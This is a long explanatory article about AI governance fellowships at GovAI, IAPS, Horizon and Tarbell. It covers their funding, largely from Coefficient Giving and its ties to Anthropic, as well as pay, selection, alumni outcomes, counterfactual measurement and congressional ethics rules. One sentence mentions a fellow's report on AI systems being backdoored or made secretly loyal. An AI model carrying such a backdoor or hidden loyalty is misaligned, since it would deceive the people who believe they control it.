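# AI governance fellowships: GovAI, IAPS, Horizon and Tarbell

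## What an AI governance fellowship is and who pays for it

AI governance means the laws, policies, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. An AI governance fellowship pays someone to learn that field by working in it, usually for three months to two years. Some fellows write research papers, while others advise a government office or report for a newspaper. The programmes are young and run largely on charitable money, much of it from a single grantmaker.

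The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) train researchers. GovAI started in 2018 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. IAPS is a think tank that grew out of the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities in 2023. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an independent nonprofit that began in 2022, places specialists in the US government and in think tanks. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms. It launched in 2022, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025).

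### Two kinds of fellowship

GovAI and IAPS offer research fellowships, in which the fellow is paid to carry out a supervised project at a research organisation. Horizon and Tarbell offer placement fellowships, in which one organisation selects and funds the fellow and another, the host, directs the daily work. The host is the government office, think tank or newsroom where the fellow works. Both kinds of fellowship differ from more familiar ways into a profession in who pays, who directs the work and who owns the result.

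| | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | The student or a sponsor | A teacher | The student, who leaves with knowledge |
| Internship | The employer, if anyone | A manager | The employer |
| Ordinary job | The employer | The employer | The employer |
| Research fellowship | The research organisation, out of donors' grants | The fellow, with a supervisor | Usually the fellow, as named author |
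| Placement fellowship | The organisation that selected the fellow, out of donors' grants | The host | The host |

These categories overlap in practice. A research fellow on a tightly specified project is close to being an intern, and a fellow whom Horizon places in a think tank may publish much as a GovAI fellow does. But the last row is the only one in which the money comes from outside the organisation that directs the fellow and uses the work. Hosts like this arrangement because the fellow costs them little. Critics object that it gives a senator's office or a newspaper a worker whom somebody else chose to pay for.

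### The case for paying for them

The argument for spending charitable money this way depends on four claims: governments, think tanks and newsrooms lack people who understand AI; paid entry routes bring in people who would not otherwise come; those people improve decisions or reporting; and the outside money does not distort their work.

The shortage is the easiest of these to check. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, says that the AI safety institutes set up by the US, British and other governments have had trouble keeping staff. Berger has a stake in this claim, since Coefficient funds part of the remedy, but the labour market makes it believable. He writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some of the people Coefficient tries to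 recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Records of unfilled posts, or a count of legislative offices with a technically trained adviser, would be better evidence than either remark.

A shortage of money can look like a shortage of knowledge. Tani describes newsrooms in financial trouble that find it hard to turn down a keen young reporter whose salary someone else pays. If such a newsroom would hire its own AI reporter as soon as it could afford one, it lacks money rather than knowledge, and the fellowship is a subsidy.

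Whether paid routes bring in new people depends on their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them work in AI policy two years later. If 60 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the counterfactual effect on the fellows' careers is 20 people. The effect on the field may be smaller, because when a former fellow takes a post that another qualified applicant would have filled, the field gains only the difference between the two candidates.

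Evaluators can't observe what would have happened without the programme, so they need a comparison group. Applicants who narrowly missed selection are a reasonable one, though a lottery among equally good finalists would provide a better one. If the rejected applicants get similar jobs at a similar rate, that weakens the claim that the fellowship led to those jobs.

Figures for alumni employment do not answer this. Berger's letter holds up MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as an early bet that paid off: Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project that went on to enrol five fellows in its first cohort, and MATS now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It also admits only 4 to 7% of applicants. People who get through a filter that fine had good prospects before they arrived, so the 80% says little about what the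 programme added. (Berger discloses in a footnote that his wife works there.)

A fellowship's success in improving decisions is harder to measure than its success in leading to jobs. One could trace a clause in a bill to a fellow's memo, or have experts rate briefings and articles without knowing who wrote them. Evidence against an effect would be fellows who spend their time on unrelated office work, or hosts whose output looks the same with and without them. When the funder, Coefficient Giving, cannot measure its final goal, it uses intermediate goals and qualitative comparison (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its example is the risk of bioterrorism, but AI governance has the same difficulty. Measurement also cannot settle disagreements about which decisions are better. A reader who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated may see a well-informed adviser who argues for stricter rules as harmful.

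The claim about distortion depends on distinguishing it from a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest exists when whoever pays for work has a stake in its outcome, even if the work is unaffected. A donor who wants new AI rules and pays for an adviser on AI rules has a conflict of interest even if the two never speak. Distortion means that the work itself has been skewed, which requires separate evidence. An instruction from a funder would establish it, and so would a steady tilt in fellows' work that colleagues on the same subject do not share. Fellows publishing things their funders dislike would be evidence against it. But a donor can also shape a field without giving any instructions, by choosing which programmes exist and which kinds of applicant they look for, so a lack of instructions in the correspondence would not rule out this kind of influence.

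Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict of interest more narrowly, as one between an individual's private interests and their duties at Coefficient. Staff who investigate grants must list their relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests where these overlap with their grantmaking, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends anything from disclosure to full recusal. These are sensible rules against favouritism, but they do not address the main objection from critics of the fellowships, which concerns Coefficient's own views and its donors' holdings.

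### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the main funder the four programmes share. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which held $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The foundation has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so Coefficient finds and investigates grants. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

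Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. By September 2026 Smith put its lifetime total at $7 billion and its likely giving for the year at $2 billion. Based on the figures in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), half of that is going to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The outside donors have also mostly paid for global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the money for Coefficient's AI grants has probably come overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

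Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, strongly influenced both the couple's giving and the early funding of AI safety. It favours causes that are important, neglected and tractable. Coefficient still chooses causes by those criteria, which led it to AI in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. The movement's reputation has suffered since, above all from the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's donors. Berger told Smith that the label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement, but that Coefficient still pays for much of its infrastructure.

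*Navigating Transformative AI*, the page for Coefficient Giving's AI fund, says that advances in AI could benefit people enormously, but lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the serious risks. Coefficient argues that charitable money is needed because companies will underinvest in safety, since the rewards for a more capable system go quickly to the company that builds it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. Berger argues that governments move too slowly to fill the gap, but philanthropy can train experts in the meantime for regulators to hire later. This is roughly the theory behind a governance fellowship. Berger recalls in his letter that a shortage of talent was one of the field's constraints in the early years, when Coefficient put most of its AI money into talent pipelines and new research centres.

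Accounts of the name change differ. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the organisation had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and wanted a name that suited an adviser to many donors. Tani reports the change alongside new hires in political communications and describes the organisation as bothered by critical coverage, particularly in Politico, which in 2023 examined its role in creating Horizon. The two motives are compatible. Money from donors other than Good Ventures had begun to rise before the rename.

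Coefficient has personal and financial ties to the AI company Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Tarbell publishes Transformer, and Coefficient is Tarbell's main funder.) Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written site whose numbers may be unreliable, estimates his stake at 0.8 to 2.5% of the company and reports that he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

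Berger rejected the suggestion that he runs Anthropic's charitable arm, saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That is a fair description of where the money has come from so far. To back it up, Coefficient will give any shares it receives from investing in AI companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's policy work stays "credibly independent", according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The promise does not cover the shares Moskovitz holds himself, which are the ones a critic would ask about.

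### Smaller funders and the share listings

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has long donated to AI safety work and invested early in Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which a panel of advisers recommends where donors, chiefly Tallinn, should send their money. The Future of Life Institute also makes grants, including to Tarbell. It is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in its development.

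The balance among funders may soon shift. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees also plan to give, and the company matched early employees' donations three to one (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits another 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing value. The company bars using those shares for lobbying or political giving, but the ban would not obviously cover grants for research or journalism training.

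Little of this money can have arrived yet. Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, but existing holders sold fewer than 24 million of them, for roughly $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so 2027 matters more than 2026 for fellowship funding. Berger's estimate of about $40 billion a year in new giving assumes that OpenAI goes public and that the new donors spend a tenth of their assets each year.

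Even then, the money may go to other causes. Coefficient expects large increases in philanthropic funding and is already spending faster, but the $3.5 billion it announced on 30 November is for global health. In the March letter, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. However, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January, forecast continued growth in that area.

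New money from donors who hold Anthropic shares would bring a new conflict of interest. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. That overstates the case today, since a fortune made at Facebook still pays for most of Coefficient's work, but it may be roughly true in 2027. These donors could also favour groups whose proposals would cost Anthropic little. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, already accuses Coefficient of withholding money from her group to serve Anthropic's interests. She has a stake in the dispute, however, and Coefficient may have had other reasons to refuse.

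Recipients can protect themselves by refusing gifts. Tarbell takes no money from companies that develop frontier AI and currently accepts no personal donations from their employees. The rule, as Transformer quotes it, covers direct gifts but leaves open whether Tarbell can take a grant from a funder such as Coefficient if an Anthropic employee has donated to that funder.

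## Research fellowships at GovAI and IAPS

GovAI and IAPS each run a full-time, three-month fellowship for people who want to work on AI policy. The pay is similar, alumni go to many of the same employers, and some people do both programmes. The main difference is that fellows on GovAI's research track choose their own question, while IAPS usually places fellows on a project that a mentor has already started.

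### From application to final project at GovAI

GovAI recruits about six months ahead. Applications for the London cohort that starts on 18 January 2027 closed in July 2026. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, candidates send a written application, and GovAI then picks some of them to take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. The second round is a paid, remote work test in August. GovAI interviews the remaining candidates and checks their references in September, then sends decisions in October.

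GovAI does not require a particular degree. It looks for clear and even-handed writing, useful expertise, good judgement about which research directions to pursue, and team fit. Team fit includes "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance". Selecting for this interest is sensible for a charity that wants to launch careers, but it also favours people who may already have been heading into the field, which makes the programme's effect harder to measure.

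GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks getting to know the field, then settle on a proposal with the supervisor's advice. They meet the supervisor weekly, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. They also attend seminars and question-and-answer sessions with experts, and comment on one another's work in progress. Research managers also coach the fellows, and in Washington each manager has about ten. The final product can be a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. After settling on a topic, fellows have only about ten weeks left, which is enough for a policy memo or a short report but tight for a study that needs new data.

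In summer 2026 GovAI added an applied track in London for people with strengths in areas such as communications, operations, events or fundraising. On this track, GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists that summer's partners as including the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Fellows have organised a series of events, designed a training programme for policymakers, written memos on live policy questions and automated parts of an organisation's internal work.

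The applied track resembles a placement fellowship, since GovAI pays the fellow and provides a desk while another organisation may benefit from the work. GovAI lists Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the organisations that have submitted projects, and both also fund GovAI. A donor can therefore end up partly paying for a fellow to work on its own project. This is harmless when the fellow is helping with a grantmaker's events, but a policy memo written for a funder ought to name that funder.

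GovAI runs fellowships in London and Washington on almost the same timetable but on different terms. For winter 2027 it pays London fellows £12,000 and can sponsor a three-month work visa. In Washington it pays $21,000, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, and accepts only people who already have the right to work in the US. Both groups get travel support, a desk and weekday lunches. GovAI launched the Washington fellowship in October 2025 and runs it as a bipartisan programme focused on American policy. Government staffers and think tank researchers can sometimes do the Washington fellowship alongside their jobs. The summer 2027 fellowships run from 7 June to 27 August in both cities, and applications closed on 22 November 2026.

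### How the IAPS fellowship differs

IAPS's next fellowship runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027. After the initial application, candidates do a written task and a short recorded interview, and finalists have a live interview in November. IAPS expects to choose its fellows by early December. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* says IAPS looks above all for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. It doesn't require technical expertise or policy experience.

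All fellows begin with two weeks in Washington, where they meet their mentors, train on AI systems and policy, and attend briefings and roundtables. They can work from Washington, London or home for the other ten weeks. Each fellow meets weekly with their mentor, who may be an IAPS researcher or an outside expert. Mauricio Baker, one of the 2026 mentors, works at the think tank RAND and at Oxford on how countries could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. An IAPS manager also coaches fellows weekly on their projects and careers, and fellows present their work in the final week. More than half of the last cohort extended the fellowship by 4 to 12 weeks.

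IAPS also has a research track and an applied track, but fellows have less freedom than at GovAI. Mentors have the final say over which fellows they take, and IAPS accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort. This arrangement probably makes fellows' work more useful to their mentors and gives fellows a closer view of how policy work gets done. GovAI research fellows get more practice at choosing research questions, which is a large part of a researcher's job.

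IAPS has raised its pay. In summer 2026, fellows received $15,000 and senior fellows $22,000, according to On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*. In spring 2027, they will receive $18,000 and $24,000, plus $3,000 if they are based in Washington or London. A non-senior IAPS fellow in Washington will therefore get $21,000, the same as GovAI pays there and equivalent to about $91,000 a year.

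| | GovAI, London | GovAI, Washington | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next cohort | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | 22 February to 14 May 2027 |
| Pay | £12,000 | $21,000 | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London |
| Location | In person | In person | Two weeks in Washington, then in person or remote |
| Visas | GovAI can sponsor one | Fellows need US work rights | IAPS sponsors none, but writes invitation letters for the opening fortnight |
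| Choice of project | The fellow on the research track; GovAI or a partner on the applied track | The fellow | Usually fits the mentor's existing work |

### Who runs and funds them

GovAI says it was founded at Yale University in 2016, two years before it set up at Oxford. According to its *Team* page, Allan Dafoe founded it with Jade Leung's help. Ben Garfinkel is now executive director, Valerie Belu directs the talent programmes and Martin Fukui heads the Washington fellowship. Dafoe is now a senior director at Google DeepMind. Leung is chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and advises the British prime minister on AI. Both remain GovAI affiliates, and both their employers have hired GovAI alumni.

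Contacts like these help fellows find work, but they also mean that GovAI studies companies and government bodies where its founders hold senior posts. While Dafoe was working at DeepMind and chairing GovAI's board of advisers, GovAI wrote a statement asking staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the relevant decisions. It also asked those with a strong conflict not to offer opinions that could bias the outcome. These rules cover only GovAI's own decisions, so they would not stop a fellow from softening a paper about a company where the fellow hopes to work. Any programme whose fellows go on to jobs in the industry it studies faces this risk.

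Peter Wildeford co-founded IAPS and is its chief strategy officer. Jenny Marron, who previously worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, is executive director, and Renan Araujo manages the talent programmes, according to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. Rethink Priorities is the fiscal sponsor of IAPS, which is not a legally separate charity. As sponsor, Rethink Priorities handles IAPS's operations, and its board has ultimate responsibility for IAPS.

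GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Paying that year's 81 fellows at current rates would cost roughly $1.4 million, so most of the budget goes to permanent researchers, programme staff and a new London office. The report names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as donors in 2025 but does not give amounts. In an older statement on conflicts of interest, GovAI said that most of its funding up to then had come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

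IAPS relies on some of the same funding. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,916,898, apparently in January 2024, for salaries and running costs, including the development of researchers. A second grant of $828,049 followed in April (Open Philanthropy, 2024), bringing the total to about $3.7 million. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations, nor any that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. The first rule is clear enough for outsiders to check, but IAPS itself decides whether relying heavily on one grantmaker would break the second.

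### What fellows have worked on

Calvin Duff spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a posting in Hong Kong, before becoming a GovAI winter fellow in 2026. His project looked at how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society. Few people in AI policy could do this work, but a diplomat who reads Chinese is well placed to do it. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* briefly describes his subject but doesn't give his conclusion or mention any official who used the work.

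Duff appears in that list because he went straight on to IAPS as a senior fellow. Yvette Bourcicot, in the same cohort, had been a senior civilian official in the US Army. She worked with The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, to help implement state AI safety laws, and brought senior people together to develop tools for verifying what AI developers do. This kind of work has no thesis to assess, so evidence of its effect would be a state agency that enforced its law differently as a result. IAPS reports no such case so far.

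Dave Banerjee's project was more conventional, a report on "AI integrity", which means making sure that nobody has tampered with an AI system, hidden a backdoor in it or made it secretly loyal to someone other than the people who think they control it. A backdoor is a concealed trigger that changes how a system behaves. The concern is that a small group could use such a system to gain power. IAPS, which had paid for the work, later hired Banerjee as a researcher, so it apparently found the report useful.

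The best-documented case of a fellow contributing to a policy process is that of Amin Oueslati, from the first IAPS cohort in 2024. The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Oueslati led The Future Society's contribution to the Code on how to identify, assess and reduce risks, then joined the organisation and represented it in the drafting groups. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the drafting. Showing that a fellow changed the Code would require comparing its successive drafts with what the fellow had proposed.

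Larger claims of influence usually concern permanent staff. IAPS (2025) reports that two bills in Congress drew on its research. It says the Chip Security Act drew on its work on verifying where AI chips are, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act drew on its proposal to reward whistleblowers who report smuggling. IAPS credits its team and does not single out fellows, but these results still show prospective fellows what the mentors can do.

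GovAI also has a longer, smaller programme, the year-long Research Scholar post, which supported 15 people in 2025. One of them, Amelia Michael, compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the US and in the United Arab Emirates. She found the totals similar. Building costs are higher in the US and permits take longer, but energy is cheaper. She concluded that if American companies want to build in the Emirates, they probably have reasons other than cost, such as subsidies or a hedge against delays at home. She treated the estimates as provisional, since nobody had yet built a data centre that large there. GovAI says its researchers discussed data centre costs with policymakers, but it names no decision that changed as a result. Some scholars work more closely with government through secondments to Britain's technology department or the OECD.

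### Admissions and alumni

GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows, or about one for every 220 applications, though the director's note in its annual report gives the number of fellows as 74. People can apply to more than one round, so an individual's odds over the year may have been a little better. In 2024, GovAI received 9,700 applications and hosted 36 fellows, a number inferred from the growth rate it reports. The number of fellows grew faster than the number of applications. IAPS chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025, or about one in 190.

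Both programmes are growing. GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports 36 fellows in the London winter cohort, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports 16 in the Washington summer cohort. IAPS had 12 fellows in 2024, lists 28 for 2026, and has up to 45 places for spring 2027.

About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields. GovAI counts technical AI safety as another field, which makes its measure stricter. Employers of the 2025 fellows include the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Institute for Law and AI. IAPS also names employers, including RAND, the Institute for Progress and the Future of Life Institute, but its fellowship page doesn't give the share of alumni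 working in the field.

IAPS published a more informative account of its first cohort, describing what each of the 12 fellows planned to do next. Six had new jobs lined up, including three at The Future Society, where those fellows had just done their projects, and one at GovAI. Two others moved on to further fellowships. Three continued their existing work at the US cybersecurity agency, the UN disarmament office and an Oxford research group. The last, Jamie Bernardi, planned to look for a job in British AI policy. He had already been a GovAI fellow and co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI governance.

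GovAI also recruits from its own fellowship. At least five of the 36 people in the London winter cohort of 2026 had jobs at GovAI by November, four as research scholars and one as a research manager. This is a reasonable way to hire, since an employer learns more from three months of someone's work than from an interview. But a job at GovAI or IAPS is weak evidence of demand from governments or companies, because the money for it comes largely from the donors who paid for the fellowship. If those donors doubled their spending on the field, the alumni figures would improve even if the training stayed the same.

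### Why job counts cannot show the programmes' effect

GovAI's 60% corresponds to the 80 out of 100 alumni in the earlier invented example. The calculation also needs the share who would have got there without GovAI, which its annual report does not give. If that share were 20%, the fellowship would be one of the better things a donor could fund, but if it were 55%, most of the money would be paying people to do what they had already planned.

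The 2026 list of IAPS fellows shows how much the programme's effect on careers could vary from person to person. Ben Carroll already worked on national security at the AI Security Institute, and Jack He had helped to set up its Australian counterpart. If they are still in AI policy in two years, that will be almost no evidence of the programme's effect. The later careers of Matteo Bulloni, a bioengineer moving into AI safety and governance, and Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot, will be better evidence. Job counts can also understate a programme's value. Carroll may return to his institute better at his job, which employment figures would not measure.

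Surveys of participants can help if the questions are right. GovAI surveyed people on its part-time Policy Program, which 16 people completed in 2025, and 90% of those who replied would strongly recommend it. This measures satisfaction, but it would be more useful to ask alumni what they would have done without the programme and which job offers they had at the time. Even then, people tend to be generous about a programme they enjoyed, especially if its staff still write their references.

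GovAI is well placed to do better. It has built its first full database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve recruitment, selection and career support. Its selection process also produces work-test scores and a list of finalists who narrowly missed a place. Adding those finalists to the database would give GovAI a comparison group with little extra work.

One year of data would not be enough. In an invented example, 60% of 80 fellows and 45% of 80 near-misses have jobs in AI governance a year later. The gap is 15 percentage points, but with groups that small the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 30 points, so the fellowship might have had a large effect or none. Four years of similar results would narrow the range to roughly 7 to 23 points. Some near-misses would also have joined IAPS or another fellowship. The comparison would then measure how much better GovAI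 is than the alternatives, which could be very little even if fellowships as a whole bring many people into the field.

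## Horizon: placing specialists in the US government

Horizon recruits people who know AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology, trains them in policy work, and pays them during placements of up to two years. GovAI and IAPS fellows mostly write for policymakers, whereas a Horizon fellow may work in an office that drafts legislation.

Congress is short of AI specialists. Apparently no member of the House of Representatives directly employs a staffer who works only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). In a typical office, the staffer who handles AI also covers several other subjects, and technical knowledge comes mainly from committee staff. Moran, a Texas Republican, looks set to be the first member to employ a dedicated AI staffer.

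### From application to placement

Applications for the 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Candidates answer written questions, do a short paid work test and have interviews, and Horizon checks their references. Horizon doesn't require policy experience, but competitive candidates can usually show that they know their technology, according to its call for applicants, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Each applicant chooses one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks.

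Training runs from January to March. It is part-time and remote, so fellows can keep their jobs, and ends with a weekend in Washington. It covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. In April and May, fellows look for hosts. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer. Horizon does not assign fellows to offices, but it selects them for the program, and its introductions probably affect where they look.

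Horizon starts paying the salary when the placement begins, usually in the summer. The host then supervises and directs all the work. Some fellows have more than one host. For example, Brian O'Neil, who had worked at several biotech startups, planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

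| Level | Typical background | Base salary, 2027 | First term | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 or more years of relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Any |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years, with leadership experience | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Any |

All fellows also get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The senior level is new, and the middle salary is 15% higher than the $113,000 given in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website.

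Horizon pays more for experienced people who can start quickly. In July 2026 it advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for work on AI security in the executive branch, with salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*).

The Career Accelerator, which Horizon launched in 2025, helps people find their own roles in AI policy. Participants get a mentor, optional training, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. The current round runs remotely from September 2026 to May 2027. Participants can also request up to $100,000, for example to support themselves in an unpaid or badly paid policy job, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The first two cohorts together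 had more than 60 participants and about $400,000 in grants, an average of less than $7,000 per participant. Horizon planned to expand the program to at least 100 to 150 people and over $1 million in grants a year, according to a job advert, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026).

Horizon is also expanding into state-level fellowships, starting with Texas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which gives no details of the posts.

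### Why an outside group may pay government staff

Agencies and Congress operate under different rules, which press accounts tend to treat as the same. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) defines a federal agency as an executive agency, a military department, a court or one of several named bodies such as the Library of Congress, a list that does not include the offices of senators and representatives. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the 2023 investigation that made Horizon controversial, stated that the 1970 act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in the federal government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from late 2025, repeated this.

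In the executive branch, the Act allows an agency to borrow an employee from an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. A federal agency must first certify the nonprofit, and all the parties sign a written agreement. The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost. The organisation that benefits more should normally pay more, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

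Some of that guidance fits Horizon awkwardly. A borrowed employee must already have held a career position at the lending organisation for at least 90 days. Agencies should not offer borrowed employees permanent jobs or use the scheme to help anyone change careers, yet helping people change careers is close to the purpose of Horizon's fellowship. Former fellows can presumably still compete for advertised posts, and Horizon may use other legal routes for some placements.

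Borrowed staff must also obey federal conflict-of-interest law. They may not take part in a matter in which they, their close family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. Horizon itself is unlikely to have a financial interest in a rule about AI chips, but it is much less clear whether the law covers a Horizon donor's investments.

Under House Ethics Committee guidelines, a House office may accept a fellow paid by someone else if the programme is "primarily of educational benefit to the participant". According to the committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees*, these guidelines have to fit a ban on private supplements, monetary or otherwise, to members' office budgets. OPM, by contrast, tells agencies to put the organisations' benefit ahead of the individual's. Horizon promises to benefit both the fellow and the host organisation.

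The Senate requires more disclosure. Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report anyone who works for them for over four weeks on outside pay. Offices file the report when the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves, according to the Senate Ethics Committee (2021). Fellows who will work full-time for more than 90 days also agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

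Both chambers of Congress limit what fellows may work on. Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Under the House manual, offices should not assign duties that would benefit the sponsor, even indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge, according to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. POGO found that the House did not require disclosure of fellows' pay. It later told Congress that when it checked the Senate's public records in April 2016, it found senators who had employed fellows without filing the forms.

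As worded, these limits fit a fellow paid by an oil company better than one from Horizon. Coefficient Giving is not a company or an industry, and it funds Horizon rather than individual fellows. A policy that its staff would welcome is also not obviously a "benefit" to it. An office could therefore follow every rule without addressing the critics' main worry.

### Leaders and donors

Remco Zwetsloot and Joan Gass founded Horizon, and fundsforNGOs lists them as its co-executive directors. Zwetsloot came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded almost entirely by Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and later the head of RAND, once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

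Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start in 2022. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. Both sums came from essentially the same donors, although the newspaper treats them as separate backers. For scale, a year's pay and stipends for 35 fellows at the middle level would have cost about $4.5 million at 2026 rates.

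The donors behind the 2024 money are harder to identify. The largest grants that year came from the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million), according to the tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that people use to give to charity through an intermediary, so the filings list the intermediary rather than the original donor. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, but these filings cannot confirm that.

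### The conflict-of-interest objection

POGO's Tim Stretton told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests, or draft legislation that could benefit its backers. By that standard, Horizon fellows funded by Coefficient should not work on AI policy, because Coefficient has a stake in it. If these facts are right, there is a conflict of interest, but not yet evidence that the money changed a law.

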